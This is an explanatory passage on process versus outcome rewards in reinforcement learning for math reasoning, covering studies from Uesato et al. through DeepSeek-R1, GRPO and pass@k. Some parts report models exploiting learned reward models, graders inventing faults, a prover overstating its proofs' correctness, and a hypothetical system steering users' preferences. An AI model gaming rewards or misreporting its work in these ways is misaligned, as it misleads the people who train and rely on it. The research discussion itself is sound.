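A is harder to score because it has no steps to label. If each right step earns a point, A gets 0 and comes last, behind even D, which has the wrong number of punches. If a developer instead requires every step to be right, A meets the requirement trivially and ties with B. So whether step labels favor showing steps depends on how the developer combines the scores. Adding up points also rewards padding, since "A minute has 60 seconds" is a right step that doesn't help Joe.

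### Step labels and result labels on school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong result, and trace error, which is the share of right results that come with at least one wrong step, so C would count as a trace error.

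Human raters marked the first major mistake in each solution, meaning a step that contains a false statement or that the solver would have to undo. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and every later one counted as incorrect. Both of C's steps are therefore incorrect, even though 15 times 25 is 375. The raters labeled 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for training.

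In the method that relied most on results, the model saw five worked examples in its prompt and then trained repeatedly on its own solutions that had reached the right number. In the contrasting method, it learned by supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's worked solutions, which Uesato and colleagues count as process feedback because the model imitates every step. They also trained two reward models. The outcome reward model predicted whether a solution would end in the right result, and the process reward model predicted whether the steps so far were right. For each test problem, the policy wrote 96 solutions, and a majority vote or a reward model selected one:

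| Training of the policy | Selection by | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on results | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on results | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Fine-tuning on worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
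| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The methods in the first two rows produced wrong results about equally often, but models trained on results alone reached right results through wrong steps much more often. In one such answer, about face masks, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right total. The trace errors are rough, though, because the 19.8% is an average of two rates: 7.9% when both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% when one was enough.

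Surprisingly, the outcome reward model's predictions agreed with the raters' step labels more often (85%) than with the result labels (77%), even though its training data contained no step labels. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. When they trained the policy that had started from five examples against this reward model, instead of directly on results, its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5%.

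They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step usually spoils the result. Their process reward model started from the outcome reward model's parameters, so the near-tie between the two doesn't show how well step labels would work on their own. Because every policy in the comparison wrote out its steps, the experiment can't show whether step labels make a policy more likely to write out steps.

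Uesato and colleagues also give a safety argument that they did not test. A system trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction could learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when it happens, its later effect on users' preferences doesn't change its reward, so training doesn't reinforce the action for that effect.

### Selecting answers by their steps

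On harder problems, step labels had a clearer advantage. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, used the MATH set of competition problems and models based on GPT-4. The researchers first fine-tuned the model that wrote the solutions to put each step on its own line. Labellers then marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable, and neutral if it was ambiguous, such as a step that was subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea. The labels therefore cover more than truth. A labeller could reject the true statement "5 plus 25 is 30" as an unreasonable step towards Joe's total.

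The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Labelling random solutions would have wasted effort on obvious errors, so the researchers favoured what they call convincing wrong-answer solutions. These reached a wrong result but got a high score from the best process reward model so far, so the model must have scored at least one step wrongly. D could be such a solution, but C could not, because its result is right.

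To test a reward model, Lightman and colleagues used best-of-N selection. The solution-writing model produced N solutions to each problem, the reward model picked the one it scored highest, and a program checked the result. On 500 test problems with 1,860 solutions each, the selected solution was right this often:

| Selection by | Right results |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
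| Majority vote | 69.6% |

The process reward model's lead grew as N increased. On 234 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and mathematics exams, it chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model.

Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the solution-writing model unchanged and only chose among its finished answers, so this was not reinforcement learning. Their experiment shows that step labels can train a better judge, but they didn't test what a model would learn if it were trained with that judge's rewards, or whether it would learn to exploit the judge.

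The two reward models also had different training data. The outcome reward model had about ten times as many solutions, drawn at random, while the process reward model had deliberately chosen ones. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison in which both kinds of model learned from the same solutions, labelled by the large process reward model. Step labels again worked better. Whole-solution labels from the large model, which could reject an answer like C, worked better than labels from checking the result. So step labels help partly by exposing right results with wrong reasoning, and partly by showing where a mistake is.

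### Why multiplying step scores can favour short answers

Best-of-N selection needs one score for each solution. Lightman and colleagues computed it by multiplying the process reward model's probabilities that each step was correct. If every step has a probability of 0.95, a three-step solution scores $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ and a ten-step solution scores $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

Some of that penalty is fair, because a longer solution has more chances to fail if each step really has a 5% chance of being wrong. But the score also drops if a writer splits the same reasoning into more lines and the reward model still gives each line a probability of being correct slightly below 1. The ten-step solution would need a probability of about 0.985 for every step to match the three-step one.

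This can only change which existing solution is chosen in best-of-N selection, but it could change what the model writes if the score is used as a reward for reinforcement learning. Under the formula for the best policy, with $\beta = 0.1$, the gap of 0.26 between the two scores would multiply the odds of the three-step version over the ten-step one by about 13. An answer of just "375", counted as a single step with a score of 0.95, would score higher than either. Scoring each solution by its weakest step would avoid this, since all three would get 0.95.

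### Step labels without labellers

Labelling steps by hand is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to compute the labels. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, build on a method that has a model finish the solution many times from a given step. The label for step $t$ is

$$c_t = \frac{\text{completions from step } t \text{ that reach the right result}}{\text{all completions from step } t}.$$

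If two of three completions from a step reach the right answer, the step scores 0.67. Earlier versions scored every step this way. Luo and colleagues instead look for the first error by repeated halving. They take a solution with a wrong final answer and complete it from its midpoint. If any completion reaches the right answer, they search the second half, and otherwise the first. For a solution with 16 steps, this takes about four rounds of completions instead of 16.

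The method produced over 1.5 million labels without human annotators. Luo and colleagues trained a process reward model on them and used its scores to weight a vote among sampled solutions. Gemini Pro's accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4%, and Gemma 2's from 42.3% to 58.2%. Voting probably accounts for some of the improvement, since an unweighted majority vote alone cut the fine-tuned model's final-answer error from 41.1% to 22.3% in the study by Uesato and colleagues.

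These automatic labels measure how likely a particular model is to finish correctly from a given point, not whether the step is correct. A model can multiply 15 by 25 as easily after C's false "5 plus 3 is 15 minutes" as after B's true first step, so both steps would get about the same label. A correct but unusual step can get a low label if the model usually fails to finish correctly from it, and the same step might get a high label with a stronger model.

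How developers use the labels also matters. Suppose a model gets Joe's question right 60% of the time from the start and 90% of the time once it has written "15 minutes". Counting the result in A as a single step, a developer could add up the chances of success after each step, or add up the changes in that chance:

| Answer | Chance at the start | After the first step | After the second step | Sum of chances | Sum of changes |
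|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | None | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | +0.4 |
| D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.6 |

Adding up the chances after each step gives B and C a bonus just for having more steps, and a useless true sentence would earn 0.6 or more. Adding up the changes in the chance from one step to the next removes that bonus, because the intermediate values cancel and leave only the final outcome minus the starting chance. But then A, B and C tie, as they would if a program checked only the result.

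*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this. Rewarding each step by the change in expected success (the advantage) leaves the best policy the same as under the original reward. Rewarding it by the expected success itself (the Q-function) can make a worse policy look best. In the paper's example, that policy falls at least 1/3 short of the best one on a scale from 0 to 1.

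### Whether results can replace step labels in theory

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues is about data that someone has already collected. Each solution comes with only a total reward, and the learner looks for step rewards that add up to the totals as closely as possible. It then trains on these estimates as if a labeller had supplied them. With high probability, the error in estimating a policy's average reward is at most a constant times

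$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of solutions, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step in some situation to how often the policy that produced the data took it.

This is surprising, because an estimate that is too high for one step and too low for the next can still give the right total. But if several routes lead to the same intermediate point and several lead on from it, the data contain many combinations of first and second halves, so errors that cancel in one combination show up in another. Jia and colleagues conclude that, given good coverage, learning from total rewards takes at most polynomially more data than learning from step rewards. Any larger gap seen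 in practice would then come from the algorithms.

The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that the total reward equals the sum of the step rewards. C doesn't meet the second condition. A program that checks for 375 gives C the full reward, so the total doesn't reflect C's false line, and no amount of data will recover it. The theorem compares a detailed and a summed version of the same reward, so it doesn't show that checking results is as good as checking reasoning.

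Coverage is also a problem for language models. If the new policy takes each of ten steps twice as often as the old one, and the routes rejoin after every step, the ratio $C$ can stay at 2. If the routes never rejoin, $C$ reaches $2^{10}$, or 1,024. When a model writes token by token, its situation is the whole text so far, so two answers can't rejoin after they differ. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of their bound essentially disappears in this case.

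A follow-up paper, *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), studies learning by trial and error. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final rewards when a similar coverage measure is small. It also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$, the number of parameters in the reward, if the learner sees only the final reward. With a reward after each step, the number grows roughly as $d^2$. So theory explains why final rewards can sometimes be enough, but it doesn't justify dropping step feedback in general.

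### DeepSeek's objections

The practical objections have had more influence. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with outcome rewards, and in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) it lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. It gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to decide whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels don't scale.
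- A policy trained against a process reward model will inevitably learn to exploit it, and retraining the reward model takes more computation and complicates the whole process.

Joe's question illustrates the first point. B uses two sentences, but the same calculation could be written in one line, as "5 × 3 × 25 = 375", or in four. Putting each step on its own line, as Lightman and colleagues did, defines where a step ends, but the policy still determines how many steps there are. The third point is more general, since a policy can exploit any learned reward model. A process reward model gives it a score to exploit at every step.

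DeepSeek says that these models are good at reranking finished answers and guiding a search, which fits Lightman and colleagues' results. In its own reinforcement learning, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. DeepSeek reports no figures for that comparison and says that its failure doesn't mean the approach can't work.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason that is not on DeepSeek's list, which is that rewards for each step would have prevented the model from learning to correct itself. This is plausible for some labelling schemes. If every step after the first mistake counts as incorrect, as in the study by Uesato and colleagues, then a correction such as "Wait, 5 times 3 is 15" gets no reward. A scheme that judged the correction separately could reward it.

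### Grading whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek itself published a way around some of these objections. Outcome rewards had brought models close to perfect scores in competitions with numerical answers, but a proof usually has no final number to check. Proof assistants such as Lean can guarantee that a proof is correct, but only if it is in a formal language. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose.

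They collected 17,503 problems from online competition archives, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. The grader wrote an analysis of the faults it found and then gave a score. Its reward was $1 - |s' - s|$, where $s'$ was its score and $s$ was the expert's.

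A grader can earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the analyses too, and trained a second model to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by this second model's rating. The second model's average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores were no less accurate. The rise is weaker evidence of better analyses than it looks, because the grader was rewarded for getting higher ratings from that same model.

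The grader's score then became the main reward for the model that wrote the proofs. That model also had to grade its own work, because it had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate grader easily found faults. Its reward, provided it kept to the required format, was

$$R = 0.76\, s + 0.24\, \big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\, m,$$

where $s$ is now the grader's score, $s'$ is the score the model gave itself and $m$ is the rating of its self-assessment. A worthless proof that the model honestly scores 0 can still earn 0.24, while the same proof presented as complete earns nothing. A complete proof that the model recognises as complete can earn 1.

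As the proofs got harder to judge, the researchers had the grader analyse each one many times and had the second model check the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this automated process replaced human labels entirely. The final system fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Experts checked the proofs. These results took a lot of computation, starting with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof, so they don't isolate what the graded reward contributed.

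Grading whole proofs answers DeepSeek's first objection, since nobody has to say where a step begins or ends. It partly answers the second, because the grader uses a limited number of expert scores to grade many new proofs. The third objection still applies because, although the second model closes one loophole, both it and the grader are learned models that a policy could exploit.

Each proof gets a single number, as each answer did in InstructGPT, so this isn't strictly process feedback. But the number depends on the reasoning, and a solution with severe omissions scores 0. Under that rubric, "375." would probably fail even though it is right. This reward favours written-out steps by design, whether or not labellers like how they look.

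### Where step rewards stand in 2026

Recent work mostly judges the steps of an answer as well as checking the result. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) gives one reason for judging steps. It conjectures that models reach right answers on science benchmarks by guessing and then verifying because outcome rewards are as high for a lucky search as for a derivation. It suggests penalising the process during training, but does not run the controlled experiment.

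Several methods listed in the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) avoid labelling steps by hand. PRIME derives step rewards from result labels and keeps updating its reward model on the policy's new answers, which should make the reward model harder to exploit. RL Tango trains the policy together with a model that checks its steps, and rewards both according to results. Outside mathematics, *FaithMed* (2026) scores each step of a medical answer against a rubric and compares it with other steps taken on similar evidence.

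The simplest combination is a weighted average, $R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) tests it on small models with $\lambda$ at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It describes process rewards as encouraging a model to break calculations into smaller parts and show them, and outcome rewards as encouraging it to skip steps where it can. Taking $R_{\text{process}}$ to be the share of steps that are right, and 0 for an answer without steps, the answers to Joe's question would score:

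| Answer | $\lambda = 0.9$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

When $\lambda$ is above two thirds, D scores higher than A, so a wrong answer with some sound working earns more than the right number alone. *VeriGate* (2026) treats this kind of conflict as the main problem, and aims to add useful step feedback without losing the reliability of a check on the result. One solution in the survey, Posterior GRPO, rewards the quality of the reasoning behind a program only if the program is correct. Under that rule, D would score 0 at every value of $\lambda$. C would still score higher than A, because its result is correct and its half-right reasoning would earn half credit.

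## Rewards for a correct result, with no labels on the steps

A program can mark an answer to Joe's question by looking for the number 375 and ignoring everything else. An outcome reward that a program computes this way is called a verifiable reward. In mathematics, developers usually have the model put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, where the program can find it. For code, the program runs what the model wrote against a set of tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds other possible checks, such as the validity of a proof or a score from a simulator.

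A program that checks only the final number gives a messy solution and a tidy one the same mark if they reach the same answer. The AI judge in the study by Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, by contrast, usually preferred solutions without backtracking. A researcher interviewed for Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* says that people's preferences about text are subjective, which makes them an imperfect target for reinforcement learning, while mathematics and code have answers that a program can verify.

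### GRPO, step by step

Developers typically train on verifiable rewards with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO does without PPO's second network, which is usually about as large as the policy, by comparing several answers to the same question:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers.
2. Each answer $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, here 1 if the result is right and 0 if it is wrong.
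3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's advantage:

$$\text{adv}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

4. Every token of the answer gets that same advantage. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

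As in PPO, there is a limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities, and usually a KL penalty.

Suppose the group consists of the four answers to Joe's question. Their rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43:

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | What becomes more or less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +0.58 | "375" with no steps: more |
| B | 1 | +0.58 | Two right steps: more |
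| C | 1 | +0.58 | A false step and a right one: more |
| D | 0 | −1.73 | A right step and a slip: less |

Training reinforces C's false line, "5 plus 3 is 15 minutes", exactly as much as B's true one. B and D open with the same correct sentence, which gets +0.58 from B and −1.73 from D. Training on this group therefore makes that correct sentence less likely and C's false line more likely.

Over many groups, most of this averages out. A model that writes "5 plus 3 is 8 minutes" will then answer 200 punches and lose the reward, so training discourages that mistake. But C's mistake doesn't hurt the result, so more samples won't remove it. This fits the high rate of trace errors that Uesato and colleagues found after training on results alone. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the general problem in its title.

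If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions, sampling 64 answers per question. Its accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. The rewards came from a model that they had trained on labels from checking results. In their comparison on a smaller model, rewarding each step worked better than scoring only whole answers. So DeepSeek had some evidence in favour of step rewards before it gave them up for R1.

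### Why steps can spread when nobody rewards them

Suppose the model's only choice on a new question is whether to show its steps. It answers 80% of questions correctly with steps and 50% without, so showing steps raises the average reward by 0.3 points. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies the odds of showing steps by $e^{3}$, or about 20. A model that starts by showing steps 30% of the time ends at about 90%, even though no one has labelled any steps or expressed a preference for them.

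If labellers choose the answer with steps 65% of the time, and the reward model learns this as a fixed bonus, the result is quite different:

| Accuracy with steps | Accuracy without | Share with steps, trained on results | Share with steps, trained on the labellers' bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 99.5% |
| 64.6% | 68.8% | 22% | 99.5% |

The last row uses text-davinci-002's accuracy on common-sense questions, which fell slightly when the model wrote out its reasoning. Rewarding correct results makes a model write steps more often where they improve accuracy and less often where they reduce it. If labellers simply prefer answers with steps, training on their preferences makes steps more common on all questions.

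The advantage of steps depends on the model having to work the answer out, so it matters that the question is new. If training repeated a few questions until the model knew the answers, "375" alone would earn as much reward as a full solution. Under the formula, a model that could pick out the right answers in advance would show steps only about 41% of the time, because correct direct answers would be kept too.

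In practice the penalty is often far weaker than 0.1. DeepSeek used 0.001 for R1-Zero, and at that setting even one extra percentage point of accuracy would multiply the odds by about 22,000 if training reached the optimum. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) drop the penalty in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They argue that a program that checks results stays accurate however far the policy moves, unlike a learned reward model.

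### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek tested the idea at scale with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which it trained directly from the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3 Base, without supervised fine-tuning. (The released R1 went through several more stages.) Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe R1-Zero's training in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper. In each of 10,400 training steps, the policy generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers, roughly 20 times as many as InstructGPT's policy generated.

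The reward had two parts with equal weight. The accuracy reward was for a correct result, checked by matching the final answer in mathematics or running tests on code. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between a pair of markers, separate from the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to reason before answering.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or to 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, it rose from about 55% to 90%. Over the same period, the average answer grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried alternative solutions.

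DeepSeek had asked for some of this. If each part of the reward is worth one point, B between the right markers earns 2 points, while a bare "375" earns 1, the same as the wrong answer D in the right format. DeepSeek therefore directly rewarded the model for including a reasoning section, and also requested one in the prompt. So we can't learn from R1-Zero whether a model would start to show its steps without being asked.

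But the published description of the format reward includes no minimum length and no requirements for what the reasoning should contain, so one line between the markers would apparently have been enough to earn the reward. The growth in length, the checking and the backtracking must have another explanation, and the obvious one is that they helped the model get hard problems right.

Reinforcement learning made checking and backtracking much more common, but "emerged" is still too strong a word, because the model already had the habit. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3 Base, the model before any reinforcement learning, on 500 MATH questions and found a fair number of answers in which it stopped to reconsider, with words such as "wait" and "aha". The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) gives a likely source in the pretraining text,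 which contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages that included answers written by OpenAI's models.

It is harder to say how much more the model reflects. In the supplement, DeepSeek counts how often ten reflective words appear, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and reports a five- to sevenfold rise during training. Because these are counts rather than rates, longer answers alone would produce some of the increase. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek interprets this pattern as the model learning different forms of reflection at different stages. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, which may explain some of the spike.

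Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same 500 questions. It reflected more often than the base model, but the answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. This doesn't show that reflection is useless, because models may reflect more on questions that are hard for them.

The measured gain from reinforcement learning also depends on the prompt used to test the model beforehand. Liu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on five benchmarks. It averaged 7.9% with R1-Zero's prompt template, 24.2% with Qwen's own template and 33.1% with the question alone. After reinforcement learning on a suitable set of questions, it reached about 40% with all three prompts. A researcher who used only R1-Zero's template would see a gain of about 32 points, mostly because that template lowered the starting score.

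### When longer answers come from the arithmetic

Researchers often read growing answers as a sign that the model is learning to reason. Liu and colleagues point to a duller possibility. In its original form, and leaving out the KL penalty and the limit on each update, GRPO maximises

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|} \text{adv}_i \, \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})},$$

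where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$, $y_{i,<t}$ is the part of it before token $t$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the answers. The trouble is the factor $1/|y_i|$, which spreads each answer's advantage over its length.

Answer D has about 15 tokens, so each gets a penalty of 1.73/15, or about 0.12. If the model had written 60 tokens before reaching 365, each would get a penalty of only 0.03. Wrong answers therefore tend to grow, because a longer one has a smaller penalty per token. When the result is right, this factor favours short answers, and even direct ones, because the single token in A gets the full reward of 0.58, while each token in B gets about 0.04.

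Dividing by the standard deviation causes a separate distortion by giving more weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. In a group of 16 answers with one wrong, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 when half are wrong, so the same difference in reward counts about twice as much.

The fix is to delete both divisions. Liu and colleagues call the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"). A, B and C then each have an advantage of +0.25 and D has −0.75, however long they are. In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only with GRPO did they keep growing after the improvement had slowed. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. PPO's formula doesn't contain the length bias, but all five open-source PPO programs the researchers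 inspected divided by length.

Other studies disagree about how large the effect is. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) attributes the longer answers mainly to wrong ones. Its comparison method produced longer answers when trained on both right and wrong answers than when trained on right answers alone. *R²PO* (2026) compared a model before and after 100 steps of GRPO on 100 GSM8K problems. Right answers stayed at about 212 tokens, while wrong ones grew from 281 to 295. This 14-token change is weak evidence because there may have been few wrong answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the bias isn't very significant in GRPO, because right and wrong answers usually contribute about equally to each update. It finds a stronger effect in a related algorithm, GSPO, where right answers dominate the updates and the model's answers become shorter.

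It is unclear whether this applies to R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues claim only that the bias may have contributed. The objective Guo and colleagues published doesn't divide by length, so if the training program followed it, this bias can't explain the growth. The supplement mentions another influence, the KL penalty. PPO applies it at each token and adds up the penalties, which may discourage long answers. GRPO applies it separately, which may leave more room for answers to grow.

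The best evidence that longer answers helped R1-Zero comes from training step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the limit on answer length. Answers became much longer and accuracy jumped at the same time, as we would expect if the old limit had been cutting off solutions.

### One format from the pretraining mix

R1-Zero's pretraining data were too large and varied to trace a format back to its source, so Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own small models in *Echo Chamber*. The data included general mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solve problems with code, in different styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 explains its solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models on GSM8K questions, with a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and counted how often the models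 used each format.

A model with 150 million parameters trained on all three sets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within the first pass through the questions. Accuracy rose most during the same period. A KL penalty ten times as strong (0.01 instead of 0.001) preserved some answers in ordinary language, with about the same final accuracy. The reweighting formula predicts this pattern.

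The formula is a worse guide to which format wins. The winner was usually the format that was most accurate at the start, even when it was not the most common. In one case, the model started with 62% of its answers in OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but still settled on TinyGSM's. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model settled on OpenMathInstruct1's format instead, although TinyGSM's was again more accurate at the start, and overall accuracy fell.

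The format a model moved to also depended on its size. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same three sets, moved to ordinary language, even though this was its rarest format and it was initially more accurate in TinyGSM's. The formula treats each format's accuracy as fixed, but training also makes the model better at the format it is using. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to answer correctly in ordinary language, while the smaller one needed the simpler code.

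So rewarding correct results doesn't always select the most accurate way of answering. A model that starts with a strong tendency to give direct answers might likewise get better at those and never learn to work step by step, even if that would be more accurate, particularly on questions where the difference in accuracy is small. The experiment didn't test this directly, since all three formats show some working.

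### Matching the reasoning to the problem

In the examples so far, one format takes over. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) found in *Select and Improve* that a model can also learn to use different ways of reasoning for different problems.

Their problems come in two types. An evaluation problem, like Joe's question, gives the starting values and asks for the result (5 × 3 × 25). An inversion problem gives the result and asks for a starting value. Joe's question would become one if it said that he threw 375 punches at 25 a minute in three-minute rounds and asked how many rounds there were. Forward reasoning applies the operations in the order given, which suits evaluation but leaves an equation to solve for inversion. Backward reasoning undoes the operations from the end (375 ÷ 25 = 15, then 15 ÷ 3 = 5), which suits inversion. The researchers used an 11-number system with scrambled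 symbols to keep the model from relying on arithmetic it had already learned.

They fine-tuned copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems with two to five operations. One copy saw only forward solutions, one saw only backward solutions, and one saw a random mixture. Then they applied GRPO with a reward for the right result. These are the accuracies (%) on problems with six to nine operations:

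| Training | Backward only | Forward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.5 | 57.0 | 47.0 |
| Then GRPO on 2 to 5 operations | 18.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Then GRPO on 6 to 9 operations | 50.8 | 58.3 | 95.7 |

The mixed model began by choosing a method roughly at random. Within about 40 steps of reinforcement learning, it was using forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. When the researchers made 75% or 90% of the training problems evaluation problems, the share of forward reasoning rose to match. The model had learned which problems suit forward reasoning, so the higher overall share doesn't show that training favours that method in general.

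The models with only one method could not make that choice. They got better at carrying out their method, at least when the training problems were harder than those in fine-tuning, but they remained poor at the type of problem the method didn't suit. Krishnamurthy and colleagues never saw a model invent the missing method.

If direct and step-by-step answers behave like forward and backward reasoning, a model rewarded for correct results could learn to show steps on arithmetic and skip them on questions where they don't help. This would be preferable to answering every question the same way, but it seems to need a starting model that already gives both kinds of answers.

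### Does reinforcement learning select abilities or add them?

These experiments bear on a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it use what it already has. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

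Suppose a base model answers each of ten questions correctly 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If, after reinforcement learning, the model always gets eight of the questions right and never the other two, its pass@1 rises to 80% and its pass@256 falls to 80%. Training has made the model far more reliable without enabling it to solve any new questions.

Real results often show a milder version of this. Shao and colleagues found in 2024 that GRPO improved the majority vote among sampled answers but not pass@k. In *Echo Chamber*, pass@64 on GSM8K fell slightly by the end of training. The most influential result, cited in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), comes from Yue and colleagues in 2025. They found that models trained with reinforcement learning were much better at pass@1, but their base models often caught up when $k$ was large enough.

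Other results suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can do. Qu describes an experiment in which Yuan and colleagues taught a model two functions, $f$ and $g$, separately and withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. The model learned the combination through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. In Qu's account, Bansal and colleagues (2026) found that reinforcement learning applied directly to partly pretrained models could raise pass@k at high $k$ as well as pass@1, whereas supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning mainly concentrated the model on answers it could already give. Even the models in *Echo Chamber* improved their pass@64 on AIME problems after training on the much easier GSM8K.

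Pass@k is also an imperfect measure of reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get a given problem right at least once in 1,000 tries about 63% of the time. Pass@k also counts an answer like C as a success despite its false step. A base model that catches up at large $k$ may do so partly through luck, so Yue and colleagues, and later Qu, recommend checking a sample of the successful solutions by hand.

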